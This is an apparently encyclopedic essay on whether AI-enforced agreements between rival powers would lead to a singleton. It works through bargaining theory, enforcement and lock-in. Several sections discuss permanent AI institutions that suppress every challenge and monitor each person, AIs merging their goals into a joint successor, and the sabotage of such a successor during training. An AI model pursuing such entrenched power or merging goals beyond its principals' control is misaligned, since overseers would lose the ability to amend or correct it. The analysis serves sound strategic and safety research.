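# AI-enforced agreements between rival powers and the argument that they lead to a singleton

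## The claim and the two meanings of "singleton"

An AI-enforced agreement is a treaty between rival powers in which an AI system monitors the parties and punishes violations, as police and courts do within a state. No such agreement exists. The idea comes from writers on AI strategy, who ask how states would behave once machines can do much of the work of negotiation, surveillance and war. Some of them argue that rivals who could trust an AI enforcer would stop competing by force altogether, and that the enforcer would become the only armed authority on Earth, a "singleton".

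This argument usually accompanies another, that advanced AI may speed up economic and military growth so much that one country outgrows the rest and dominates them. If no country manages this, and nobody can tell who would win a contest, every party might do better by having its AIs negotiate a settlement. Each would give up its hard power (its capacity to compel others by force, including its weapons and its control of infrastructure others depend on) in return for a guaranteed share of whatever the future holds. Under both arguments, hard power ends up permanently in one place.

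*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a survey of the problems that very rapid AI progress might bring, describes the same two possibilities. A country or coalition could become more powerful than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers could agree to stronger global governance to manage the pace of technology and avoid racing one another. The paper also describes "treaty bots", third-party AIs that would verifiably enforce an agreement between two parties, which states find hard to arrange today. It claims only that explosive growth may make global government more likely. Proponents of a stronger claim speculate that the world may never see sustained competition for control of the future.

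A singleton could come about through domination by one runaway country, which is a familiar idea, or through negotiation between rivals. The negotiated route sounds odd because states have not behaved this way. They spend heavily on armies that they would all be better off without, and the usual explanation is that a country that disarms has only its neighbours' promises to keep it safe. AI is supposed to provide a firmer guarantee.

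### What counts as a singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and first used it in informal remarks in 2002. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), which appeared in a journal in 2006, applies the word to a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It must also have no independent neighbours within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if self-governing space colonies could reach it.

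Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a world state, whether democratic or dictatorial, and a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than people) that nobody could threaten or thwart. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, those values and the people who held them would together form an "agency" in his sense. A moral code could also be a singleton if it required followers to favour one another. Once enough agents follow such a code and can tell who else does, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may spread to everyone although nobody is in command. Bostrom adds that the code must prescribe enough to coordinate behaviour across world society, so a universal rule of politeness would presumably not qualify.

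He says all these cases share the ability to solve global coordination problems, where each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Dangerous arms races are first on his list of such problems.

The word "singleton" has two meanings, and the argument about AI-enforced agreements looks very different under each. In the broad sense, a singleton is any world order that can solve all major global coordination problems at the highest level. Self-enforcing norms can count as a singleton in this sense. In the narrow sense, a singleton is one agent or institution that holds the decisive means of force worldwide and has no rival.

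Every militarily capable state could sign a set of treaties covering weapons, territory, resources and space. Each would keep its own forces and use AIs to watch the others, and a state that cheated would lose its trade or face retaliation from the rest. If this arrangement worked and lasted, it would be a singleton in the broad sense but not in the narrow sense, because nobody would have a monopoly of force. If the same states handed their arsenals to one AI they had built together, they would create a singleton in both senses. A single treaty capping one kind of weapon would not create a singleton in either sense, even if every party kept it, because it would leave most coordination problems unsolved.

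So a fully enforced and sufficiently comprehensive global agreement is a broad singleton by definition, but that tells us little about who would hold the weapons. The claim that enforced agreements will converge on one holder of force is a prediction, and it could be false. It is easy to move from the first claim to the second without noticing. From here on, the question is the narrow one of whether credible enforcement among rivals needs a single supreme enforcer or can stay divided among many parties.

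The same distinction affects how much weight to put on Bostrom's singleton hypothesis, that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not, but says the question is open. His main historical evidence is a long trend towards larger units of organisation, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states, and lately to multinational organisations and regional alliances. Most of these recent organisations and alliances command no forces of their own. They are evidence that coordination has spread, which supports the hypothesis in the broad sense, but they provide little evidence about a monopoly of force.

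He says that surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI might help a singleton to form, while cryptography might hinder the kinds that rely on strong central control. He also describes a narrow singleton in which an agency with a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology uses that lead to stop everyone else from catching up. But this is the runaway country again, with no agreement involved. He suggests that support for a singleton by consent could build as coordination problems worsen or after a catastrophe, and points to the League of Nations and the United Nations, which both grew out of world wars. Neither ever took command of the great powers' armies, so a reader who accepts his hypothesis would still need to make most of the case for a negotiated monopoly of force.

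Bostrom imagines a narrow singleton that subtly enforces only background conditions such as security, and whose inhabitants hardly notice it while they pursue goals of every kind. Proponents of the negotiated settlement likewise claim only that it would hold a monopoly on hard power. Whether persuasion and cultural change stay open to competition would depend on what the parties wanted when they signed.

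Whether a singleton would be good is a separate question. It could end arms races, but if it went bad there would be no better-run neighbour to overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as an example. The terms of the settlement would also reflect who held power when it was agreed. If the negotiating AIs were loyal to particular leaders rather than to their countries, those leaders could divide the world among themselves and make the division permanent.

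### Verification, enforcement and decisive advantage

Suppose two powers agree to cap the size of their AI data centres. Verification means finding out whether each of them keeps to the cap, for instance through satellite images, electricity readings or on-site inspections. It does not include punishing violations, and it does not require a common inspector. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. It supports separate efforts by each country to check that the other complies.

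Enforcement begins when a check finds a violation. It can be central, where one body stronger than any of the parties punishes the violation, or decentralised, where the parties do it themselves. In the decentralised case, the wronged power might resume building, cut off the supply of chips, organise sanctions, or make its own restraint depend on the other's. An arrangement can mix the two, with a shared body that finds violations and member states that punish them.

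Decentralised enforcement works only while the victims can still hurt the cheat. Once one party has a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in capability large enough to overpower all rivals, the others' threats are empty. If breaking the cap yields only a slightly better model, the other side has time to respond, but if it yields a decisive advantage within months, finding the violation after a year is too late. Enforcement therefore depends largely on whether the other side can detect cheating and react before the cheat gains a decisive advantage, and nobody yet knows whether it could with advanced AI.

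### The argument in five steps

Laid out in order, the case for a negotiated singleton runs as follows.

1. Rival powers would do better with a deal than with a fight.
2. They fail to make such deals because nobody can credibly enforce them.
3. Advanced AI can supply the enforcement.
4. An enforcer able to bind great powers must itself hold the hard power, in one place.
5. Once such deals begin, they widen until they cover all hard power, and they last for good.

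The claim that a deal beats a fight belongs to bargaining theory, which starts from the fact that fighting destroys things the parties could have divided. Uncertainty about who would win is a further reason to make a deal. In *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of work for the research organisation Forethought, finm (2026) argues that while the United States and China cannot tell which of them would win, both should prefer a guaranteed share of future power to the gamble. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental work.) The gain from such a deal shrinks as it becomes clearer who would win.

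A toy calculation shows why. Suppose each side values a share of the future by the square root of its size, so that half of everything is worth about 71% as much as the whole. If each side has an even chance of winning everything, each would accept any guaranteed share above 25%, which leaves 50% to bargain over. If one side instead has a 90% chance of winning, it will want at least 81%, the other will accept anything above 1%, and only 18% is left to bargain over. The square root is arbitrary, but the pattern holds for any two parties that both care more about their first half of the world than about their second.

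Even parties with incompatible goals could avoid war by agreeing to a suitably weighted lottery. The exception is a party that values its rival's losses for their own sake.

None of this helps if the parties cannot rely on the deal. A commitment problem arises when both sides would prefer a deal but at least one would later gain by breaking it, so they never make it. They can solve this with a credible commitment, a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it is impossible or would leave the promiser worse off. Bargaining theory explains when commitments fail, and the historical record shows how rivals have dealt with the problem. Rapid AI progress may make the problem harder, because it shifts power faster, which makes promises about the future less believable, and it makes losing worse. Proponents expect the higher stakes to make rivals negotiate, but they could as easily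 lead a frightened government to strike first. The argument requires AI to improve coordination faster than it improves the prospects of whoever attacks or races ahead, and its proponents have not shown that it will.

Whether AI can enforce agreements is partly a technical question, and the behaviour of current systems is evidence about it. For this to work, AIs have to be able to construct a deal that they can check, and the people in charge have to trust them with it. Software allows arrangements that no human institution does. Rivals could inspect an AI's weights (the numbers that are set in training and determine its behaviour), keep those weights in joint custody, or train a joint successor, an AI that the rivals or their AIs would design together to replace their separate systems and carry out the agreement. But inspecting weights does not by itself reveal how a model will act, one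 side could sabotage a joint successor during training, and every tool used for checking must itself be checked.

Proponents reply that a deal needs only enough verification to make it better than the alternative, which might be war or falling hopelessly behind. That seems right, but it leaves open how much verification is enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could reassure other countries about its use of powerful AI, counts verification between countries among the problems that still need technical work. It also notes that existing training methods sometimes fail to make AI systems behave as intended, and it raises a drawback that enthusiasts tend to overlook. If a country can make binding promises about its AI, adversaries can demand them, so the ability to commit might make the country easier to coerce.

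The narrow claim depends on the step from enforcement to hard power in one place. Without that step, the other four lead to permanent, well-kept agreements among armed powers, which amount to a singleton in the broad sense at most. AI does not obviously favour concentrating hard power in this way. Alongside treaty bots, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI that lets a country bind itself irrevocably, for instance to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction even when retaliating would also hurt that country. This is also enforcement technology, but it leaves the weapons with the countries that already hold them.

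People who favour early deals disagree on the same point. finm expects treaties between major powers to need AI-enabled monitoring and enforcement, but thinks that sharing resources could make the future more pluralistic. OscarD, a commenter on finm's post, would prefer a single "consensus" superintelligence over which the United States and China each have some influence, partly because it would solve the enforcement problem. Formal models of agreements without a central enforcer, experiments on who should punish, the history of leagues and federations, and current treaty proposals all bear on this step.

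The final step has the least direct evidence, since nobody has observed an institution that lasts for ever. It rests on arguments about why small deals would grow and on scenarios in which they do. The end state is called lock-in, meaning that nobody can dislodge an institution or a set of goals any longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI-enforced agreements could persist indefinitely even if both parties came to regret them, and that a global government without competitors could keep its constitution for an extremely long time. Bostrom says only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", if its security technology could suppress every internal challenge. But the parties can anticipate this risk. finm wants mechanisms for voiding deals that were clearly misconceived when they were made, and another commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, suggests that a deal might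 fix only general principles of exchange and leave wiser successors to interpret them. An AI that can enforce a treaty for ever can presumably enforce an exit clause too, and powers that fear being stuck with a bad deal have good reason to ask for one.

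## Bargaining theory: why rivals fight when a deal would suit both

If fighting destroys things that rivals could have divided, they should settle beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them and argued that the usual explanations leave this unanswered. The lack of a world government to stop states from fighting doesn't explain why they fail to settle, and neither does a country's expectation that it would gain more than it lost, because a country that expects to win would still rather receive its winnings without a war.

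### The range of settlements

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1 to each. A would win a war 60% of the time, and war would cause each side losses worth 0.1. Fighting is worth 0.5 to A (0.6 minus 0.1) and 0.3 to B (0.4 minus 0.1), so any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both. In general, if A wins with probability p, and war causes losses of a to A and b to B, the acceptable splits give A between p − a and p + b. The range is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from war. Lopsided odds shift the range but don't eliminate it. If A were 90% likely to win, it would accept no less than 0.8, and B would still do better to concede that than to fight.

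The result assumes that each state acts as a single decision-maker, that neither likes gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the prize finely. Fearon found three obstacles that could still block a deal between rational states: secrets they have reason to lie about, promises they cannot make credible, and stakes they cannot divide.

Secrets can prevent a deal because they let both sides be optimistic about winning. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 60%, B puts its own at 70%, and each expects fighting to lose it a tenth of the prize's value. A then wants at least 50% of the prize and B at least 60%, so no split satisfies both. Pooling their information would bring the two estimates together, but each side also wants a good bargain, which gives it a reason to exaggerate its strength or to hide it. In Fearon's model, talk that carries no risk or expense doesn't change A's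 demand, because B would make whichever announcement got the smallest demand from A, whether B was weak or determined. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement. A signal is informative only if a weaker state would hesitate to copy it. Mobilising troops is such a signal, but it can also start the war.

His best example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not persuade the Russians by telling them this, because they had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

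Secrets may matter less than this example suggests. If leaders suspect that the other side knows something they don't, unexpectedly tough bargaining should lower their estimate of their own chances of winning a war. Fearon knew of no clear case in which this had happened. He suggested that the difficulty of forecasting a war might be a more important cause of disagreement than secrets. If so, a forecasting system that both sides trusted could prevent some wars without handling any secrets.

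Fearon thought that truly indivisible stakes were rare, since states can usually add side payments or link one issue to another. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that indivisible stakes are not a separate cause of war at all. If A and B cannot split the territory, they can hold a lottery that gives A the whole of it with probability 0.6. The lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, against 0.5 and 0.3 from war. But if B loses the draw, it has nothing, and war is still worth 0.3 to it, so it will fight unless something stops it. If A loses, it has even more reason to fight. The problem is therefore that neither side can credibly promise to accept losing the lottery.

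A deal is harder to reach when a party values its rival's losses, because the destruction that makes war wasteful also becomes a reason to fight. In the 60% example, if each side values a loss to the other at half as much as an equal gain to itself, the range of acceptable splits shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.07. The range closes once both value the other's loss as highly as their own gain. If only one side is spiteful, the range narrows but never closes, because the other side will still accept a smaller share to avoid the damage. Ordinary hostility between great powers is probably much too weak to rule out a deal.

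### Shifting power

The remaining obstacle is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even between states that know everything about each other. Fearon described such a war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one although neither is bent on conquest. The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect to be invaded.

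Suppose two rivals, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A war in the first period decides who gets the prize in both. A would win a war with probability 0.8 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.2 in the first period or 0.1 in the second.

If A fights at once, it expects 0.8 of a total prize of 2, minus 0.2, which is 1.4. B would rather make a deal, but in the first period it can offer A at most the whole prize for that period, worth 1. In the second period, B could get 0.7 by fighting, so it will never leave A more than 0.3. If B dictates the terms, as the rising state does in Fearon's version, A gets only 0.1, which is what war would then be worth to it. A therefore gets 1.1 by waiting, or 1.3 at most, so it fights. Both sides would have done better with a deal that gave A 0.8 and B 0.2 in each period.

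| | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| A fights in the first period | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| A waits, with no enforcer | 1.1 to 1.3 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| An enforced 0.8/0.2 split in both periods | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Powell derived a general condition for this kind of breakdown. War follows if the shift in power between one round of bargaining and the next is larger than the surplus that peace would save. In the example, what B can secure by fighting rises from 0.2 to 0.7, a shift of 0.5, while the surplus is only 0.4 (the 2 on offer, less the 1.4 that A and the 0.2 that B could get from immediate war). If A's chance of winning had fallen only to 0.6, A would have got at least 1.5 by waiting, more than the 1.4 from immediate war, so it would have kept the peace without an enforcer.

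European leaders faced a similar problem before 1914. German leaders watched Russia's army grow and feared what Russia would do in the Balkans once it was stronger. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint there, but Fearon judged such a deal so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He thought fear of decline made German leaders more willing to risk war, but did not cause the war by itself.

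Powell's main historical argument is that secrets alone cannot explain why some wars start or last. If secrets were the only obstacle to a deal, states would become less likely to fight as they learned more about each other. But Britain moved towards war in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted, because it realised it would rather fight him than satisfy him. Long civil wars are also hard to explain by ignorance. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, long enough for each side to learn what the other could do. An AI that only exchanged information between rivals would not prevent wars of this kind.

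Powell also described a commitment problem that can arise without a shift in power. Suppose two states must spend 30% of their combined resources every year to deter each other, while a war would permanently destroy 20%. If they care enough about the future, at least one will prefer a war that might remove the threat. President Eisenhower raised this possibility in 1953, when he wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. An enforcer that let both sides disarm safely would remove this motive for war too.

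### What an enforcer would have to do

An enforcer has to detect violations, make them cost more than they gain, and handle military secrets without leaking them.

In the two-period example, the 0.8/0.2 split leaves B only 0.2 in the second period, when it could use its new strength to take as much as 0.9. B could gain up to 0.7 by breaking the treaty, so the punishment must outweigh that gain. Better terms would allow a lighter punishment. If B gave A everything in the first period and half the prize in the second, A would get 1.5 in total and B would get 0.5. Both sides would still prefer the deal to war, and B would gain at most 0.4 by cheating.

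Poor detection raises the punishment needed. If the enforcer catches only half of all violations, it has to double the punishment, to 0.8 under the front-loaded deal and 1.4 under the even one. The second figure is more than the whole prize is worth in that period. The enforcer also has to act before the cheater is too strong to punish.

The penalties that states face today for breaking agreements are probably too small to deter cheating. *Demonstrating Restraint* makes this point about American promises not to use powerful AI against other countries. Voters may not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, especially if the deception paid off, and a fine that looks enormous now could be trivial after very rapid economic growth. A sincere promise by one government also does not bind the next. An enforcer would therefore need penalties that grow with the cheater's power and do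 not depend on who is in office.

An intermediary can give away a secret without stating it. If one had inspected both armies in 1903 and told Russia only that the odds were even, Russia would have known that Japan was hiding something, and it might have sent more troops before agreeing to anything. The parties could instead promise in advance to accept whatever split the intermediary worked out, but that promise would also need enforcing. Detection raises a similar problem, because an inspector looking for a hidden data centre may see other things that its owner has good reason to hide.

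Reducing the temptation can solve part of the problem. Fearon pointed out that a rising state may want to give away some of the sources of its new strength, since this could prevent an attack on it. European powers sometimes did this in the age of balance-of-power diplomacy by letting rivals make matching gains. The AI equivalent might be sharing chips or models. This works best in small steps. In a later model by Fearon, which Powell discusses, states that bargain over sources of power never fight as long as each small concession changes the odds of war only slightly, although the weaker side may lose ground steadily. A concession that makes the odds jump can lead to war, and handing over a model that confers a decisive advantage would presumably make them jump.

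Bargaining theory leaves open how many enforcers are needed. Fearon writes of the need for a third party able to guarantee agreements, and he compares states to two gunslingers who lack an effective sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Meeting repeatedly does not help them, because whoever is shot dead cannot retaliate. A sheriff would solve their problem, but so might friends who had credibly sworn to avenge whichever of them was shot.

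The same is true of the two-period example. The figures already include whatever A can do with its remaining forces, and that is too little, so B must face some additional punishment. It could come from a court with its own army, from other countries that cut off B's trade, or from A itself, if A had built a retaliatory force that survived its decline. Suppose that such a force raised B's cost of a later war from 0.1 to 0.3, and that B believed A would use it. B would then do better to concede up to half of the second-period prize than to fight, and A could get as much as 1.5 by waiting, with no third party involved. Fearon and Powell's results show that rivals need enforcement, but the conclusion that they need a single enforcer requires a further premise. Their results also don't settle whether threats by many parties hold up over time, which is a question for models of repeated games.

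Even a perfect treaty enforcer would not remove one cause of war. Powell showed that a ruling faction may choose war because victory would help it stay in power, even when peace would leave the country richer. Its domestic rivals could in principle promise it a share of the benefits of peace in return for not fighting, but they cannot make that promise credible. A treaty between countries would not bind those rivals unless it also covered domestic politics, which few governments would welcome.

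### Whether war would come before the deal

Powell's condition makes precise the objection that rapid AI progress could bring war before any deal, because the condition is easier to meet when power shifts faster. A state that expected to fall hopelessly behind could launch a preventive war, as A does in the example, or strike pre-emptively because whoever moves first has an advantage.

First-strike advantages narrow the range of settlements. In the earlier example, A would win the territory 60% of the time. If its chance is instead 75% when it attacks first and 45% when B does, A needs at least 0.65 of the territory to refrain from attacking, but B will leave it no more than 0.55. Both sides would still prefer some deals to war, but none of those deals is self-enforcing, because at least one side would gain by attacking first. Powell treated this as another shift in power, since a state that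 keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to take the objection seriously. Governments can count missiles but have no good way to measure AI capability, so rivals may disagree badly about who is ahead. A secret cyberattack could compromise a country's forces without its knowledge. Some analysts also worry that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers or make missile defence impenetrable, which would neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent. Even unfounded fears like these could make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

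How far AI would shift power is disputed. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon himself doubts that AI would undo nuclear deterrence, because states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, a country that fell far behind in AI could still make an attack on it ruinous, because its retaliatory force would survive.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike is worthwhile. Leaving aside the cost of mounting the strike, a 50% chance of disarming the enemy justifies it only if the prize is at least as large as the damage from failure. At a 10% chance, the prize must be at least nine times as large as the damage. The paper argues that no such restraint applies to a race to AGI, because the first country to build an AGI that serves it would dominate everyone else. That is a reason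 to race rather than to attack, and it holds only if a decisive advantage is attainable. But a race can produce the kind of power shift that makes others consider attacking.

Proponents reply that higher stakes also make a deal more valuable, which is only partly right. Suppose the prize in the two-period example becomes ten times as large, while the costs of war stay the same. Fighting at once is now worth 15.8 to A and waiting is worth at most 12.1, so A's minimum gain from attacking rises from 0.1 to 3.7. The enforced split still leaves each side only 0.2 better off than war, while B's temptation to break it grows roughly tenfold. If war also becomes ten times as destructive, the value of an enforcer rises tenfold, but without one A still chooses to fight.

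The reply is stronger if the parties much prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble, as in the earlier square-root calculation, but higher stakes only make them want a guarantee more and do not provide one. Faster diplomacy might help somewhat, because Powell's condition concerns the shift between one round of bargaining and the next, and AI negotiators could shorten the rounds. It would not help much against a sudden breakthrough.

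Bargaining theory cannot predict which of these pressures would prevail. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a coin landed heads. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that writers who have considered preventive war over AI disagree widely about how likely it is.

The same paper offers some grounds for optimism. A rival deciding whether to attack would have to consider whether a decisive advantage is possible at all, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether the United States would use it to destroy the rival. If the rival gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, its chance of destruction is one in eight. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack. The rival may also expect to catch up later, in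 which case the guarantee only has to last until then.

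## Arguments that enforced deals end in one permanent authority

Suppose rival powers avoid a war and sign a first deal that an AI can enforce, such as a cap on data centres or a ban on one kind of weapon. Proponents of the negotiated singleton expect this deal to lead to others, until one body permanently holds all hard power. Their arguments concern the nature of force, why deals would widen, how long an AI institution could last, and the possibility that AIs would merge their goals. Some of these arguments support a permanent settlement but not a single holder of force, so they need separate treatment.

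### How strong an enforcer has to be

An enforcer can deter a violation by making it unprofitable, and a small force can do this to a much larger one. So although a party that keeps its weapons can go back on its word, the weapons don't have to pass to an enforcer stronger than any coalition that might defy it.

Suppose A, B and C each hold a share of some resource, with each share worth 30, and A and B consider seizing C's share and splitting it for a gain of 15 each. An enforcer that could reliably destroy 20 worth of each attacker's property would deter them, even if their armies were a hundred times as strong as its own. It would fail if A and B could disable it first, so being able to survive an attack matters more than being able to win a war. States already rely on this principle when they hide nuclear missiles in submarines. C could also punish the attackers itself, or several countries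 could share the task, as long as enough of their forces would survive.

The case for a supreme enforcer is stronger when a violation would bring a decisive advantage within days or weeks, because punishment would come too late and the enforcer would have to prevent the violation. It might station inspectors in every large data centre and cut the power before a forbidden training run finished. Such control over infrastructure the parties depend on is a form of hard power, but it is much less than command of every army. A government could still use its own troops to throw the inspectors out. This would alert the other parties, but the warning would help them only if they had enough time to react.

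Penalties have to keep pace with economic growth, so the parties would also have to keep strengthening the enforcer or make it much stronger than necessary from the start. The second option is convenient but dangerous, because an enforcer that can defeat all the parties together can also stop them from amending the treaty, leaving them no remedy if the enforcer's design turned out to be faulty. Sensible parties would therefore want the weakest enforcer that could uphold the treaty. They would need one stronger than all of them combined only if violations succeeded too fast for anyone to punish, or if growth made it impractical to keep adjusting the enforcer's strength.

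### Whether small deals would widen

Proponents expect small agreements to accumulate, perhaps quickly, instead of one grand bargain appearing all at once. They think this will happen because every party would rather settle the distribution of hard power for good than leave it open to challenge. They reason that if all the parties prefer some agreement to competing, they will also prefer it to be permanent.

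How much the parties prefer a permanent deal to competing depends on their attitude to risk. A party that values resources by their square root, as in the earlier calculation, much prefers a guaranteed half to an even chance of getting everything. A party that values every extra unit of resources equally is indifferent between the two, so a permanent deal benefits it only by saving the resources it would have spent on competing.

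Even cautious parties may find a permanent deal harder to reach than a short one. Suppose A and B agree that they are evenly matched this year, but each thinks it would have a 70% chance of winning a contest in twenty years. They can easily accept an even split for the next year. But suppose they are cautious and value a share by its square root. Even if we ignore what competition would destroy, each would hold out for at least 49% of a permanent split, which leaves only 2% to bargain over. If they valued every extra unit equally, each would want at least 70% of whatever competition would leave intact, and no split could satisfy both unless competition would destroy at least two-sevenths of the prize.

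The parties must also expect to keep wanting what they want today. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 a year to a country if the terms suit it, but there is a one in five chance that the country will come to see them as a serious mistake that leaves it 30 a year worse off. A permanent treaty is then worth 2 a year on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30). If the country could leave a treaty that went wrong, the average would be 8. The country should therefore want an exit clause even if the clause made the treaty considerably weaker.

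Proponents reasonably reply that a country that can leave at will can wait until it is strong and then leave, which brings back the commitment problem. A fixed expiry date may be no better. In the two-period example that illustrated Powell's model, a treaty that lapsed after the first period would leave A as exposed as before, so A would still attack at the start. Requiring unanimous consent to exit avoids this, but a rival that profits from the mistake could refuse consent. The parties could instead have the enforcer restore the original balance of forces before a treaty lapsed, although that would be difficult if their economies had grown at very different rates. The most likely compromise is probably a deal that bans attacks permanently and leaves most other terms open to revision.

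No treaty can list every future dispute. A treaty that divides the Earth may not settle who owns an asteroid, or whether a country may create a billion digital citizens and claim votes for them. If the parties renegotiate, each needs some bargaining power, which a party that has surrendered all its hard power may lack. If the enforcer decides, it makes the rules as well as enforcing them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which asks whether AGI could make institutions last for millions of years, describes how AI judges might handle such cases. An institution could store its purposes in one or more AI minds, start fresh copies when an unclear case came up, give each copy the evidence in a different order, and compare their answers. This would make the rulings less arbitrary, but the judges would still have power over questions that nobody had considered at the signing.

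The same work gives the best reasons to think deals could widen gradually. An institution doesn't have to pay for permanence at the start. It can aim to last a few decades, then invest in lasting a few centuries, improving its technology along the way. Its founders can also put off deciding which values to make permanent. Central enforcement of international agreements may have mostly fixed costs, so extending it would be cheap, though Forethought allows that other factors could make each further gain in stability more expensive.

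Even if extending a treaty is easy, the extension has to be worth having. If a treaty on the most destructive weapons cut the yearly risk of a ruinous war from 1% to 0.1%, a further treaty on all other forces could remove at most the remaining 0.1%, and it would require each government to give up its last protection against a failure of the enforcer. However, rivalry tends to move to whatever a treaty leaves out, which gives governments a reason to extend it. A cap on data centres, for instance, would push competition into better algorithms. Deals would probably keep widening only where powers could easily find substitutes for what they had given up.

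### How long an AI institution could last

*AGI and Lock-in* makes three claims that assume AGI exists. First, people could preserve detailed specifications of goals far into the future without losing information. Second, with enough investment, they could build institutions out of AGI systems that would very probably pursue those goals until an outside force stopped them or the goals required them to stop. Third, such an institution could last for millions of years, perhaps trillions, if most of the leading military and economic powers founded it together and equipped it to defend itself.

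The claim about information is the easiest to accept. Suppose each copy of a stored bit has a 1% chance of flipping between checks. A majority vote among three copies then gives the wrong value about once in 3,400 checks, and a vote among five about once in 100,000. This assumes the copies fail independently, which is reasonable for hardware faults but not for a deliberate attack or a large explosion, though keeping copies in many places protects against the explosion.

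Goals are harder to preserve than data, because an AI that learns about the world may change what it is trying to do. Forethought suggests often resetting systems to a tested state, having less-informed copies supervise those that have learned more, and putting important decisions to several fresh copies. An institution that feared goal drift enough could halt technological and philosophical progress so that it never faced an unfamiliar case. Forethought is less sure of this part of the argument, because nobody has identified and ruled out every possible source of drift.

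The claim about millions of years is conditional, because the detailed argument that nobody could overthrow the institution assumes that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then run more loyal AIs than there are people and, if necessary, assign one to watch each person. Forethought estimated that machines renting for about $10 an hour in 2022 could already perform roughly as many calculations as a human brain, or more, so the hardware would be affordable. This argument is evidence that a singleton could last, but it assumes that the powers have already agreed to create one.

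Forethought says it is mostly discussing feasibility rather than likelihood. It considers getting powerful actors to agree a significantly larger obstacle than expense. It speculates that rivals could jointly design an AI around a compromise between their goals and arm it to enforce that compromise.

Part of the technical optimism also depends on the enforcer being dominant. Forethought argues that a lasting institution needs only a relatively simple way to make AIs pursue the intended goals. Its systems could be slow, expensive and no more capable than people, because the institution could forbid anyone to run better ones. An enforcer among armed rivals could not impose such a ban until it had disarmed them. Before then, its systems would have to keep up with the rivals' best, and the simple method might not be enough for systems that capable.

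A divided world could be permanent too. Forethought counts it as a kind of lock-in if independent groups colonise space in different directions and global coordination becomes impossible for ever. Discussing alien civilisations, it notes that if nobody could successfully attack occupied territory, each territory could keep its own institutions indefinitely. The same reasoning applies to rival powers on Earth if defence becomes much easier than attack. A single global institution would be more durable in one respect, because no outsider could invade it. The "Thousand-Year Reich", by contrast, lasted twelve years because other states defeated it. However, Forethought's main uncertainty about military threats is whether a hacker could do worldwide damage in a centralised world that would be impossible in a more divided one.

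### Merging goals

AIs might avoid having to enforce a deal by merging. In *trade or merge?*, a post to a mailing list about AI, Dai (2008) compared them to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of this but have more trouble making managers and employees serve the owners. Two AIs could avoid that trouble by building a joint successor whose goals were a weighted average of their own and giving it all their information and assets. They would have to check its goals only once, while building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI was running. He suggested that any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into a singleton.

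The weights in such an average are not the same as shares. Suppose A and B are dividing a resource of size 1, A's share is x, and they agree to give A's goals a weight of 2/3 and B's a weight of 1/3. If both value resources linearly, so that each extra unit is worth as much as the last, the successor maximises

(2/3)x + (1/3)(1 − x) = 1/3 + x/3.

This is largest when x = 1, so A gets everything. If both have logarithmic values, so that every doubling of a share is worth the same, the successor maximises

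(2/3) ln x + (1/3) ln(1 − x).

This is largest when x = 2/3, so A gets twice as much as B.

In the linear case, B would refuse to merge if it could get anything without merging. Changing the weights wouldn't help much, because B gets nothing if its weight is below a half and everything if it is above a half, and at exactly a half the successor is indifferent between all splits. The parties would have to specify the split directly, or have the successor draw lots when first switched on, with a 2/3 chance of serving A alone.

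*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes two cases in which AIs would refuse to merge in the way Dai had earlier proposed. In one, an AI wants at least 60% of the accessible universe turned into paperclips, another wants at least 60% turned into staples, and neither values any smaller share. A successor that averaged their goals would pursue whichever was even slightly more likely to succeed. The AI with the less likely goal would know this in advance and refuse to merge. It would agree only if the successor chose by something close to a coin toss, but standard decision theory gives the successor no reason to toss a coin when one option is better.

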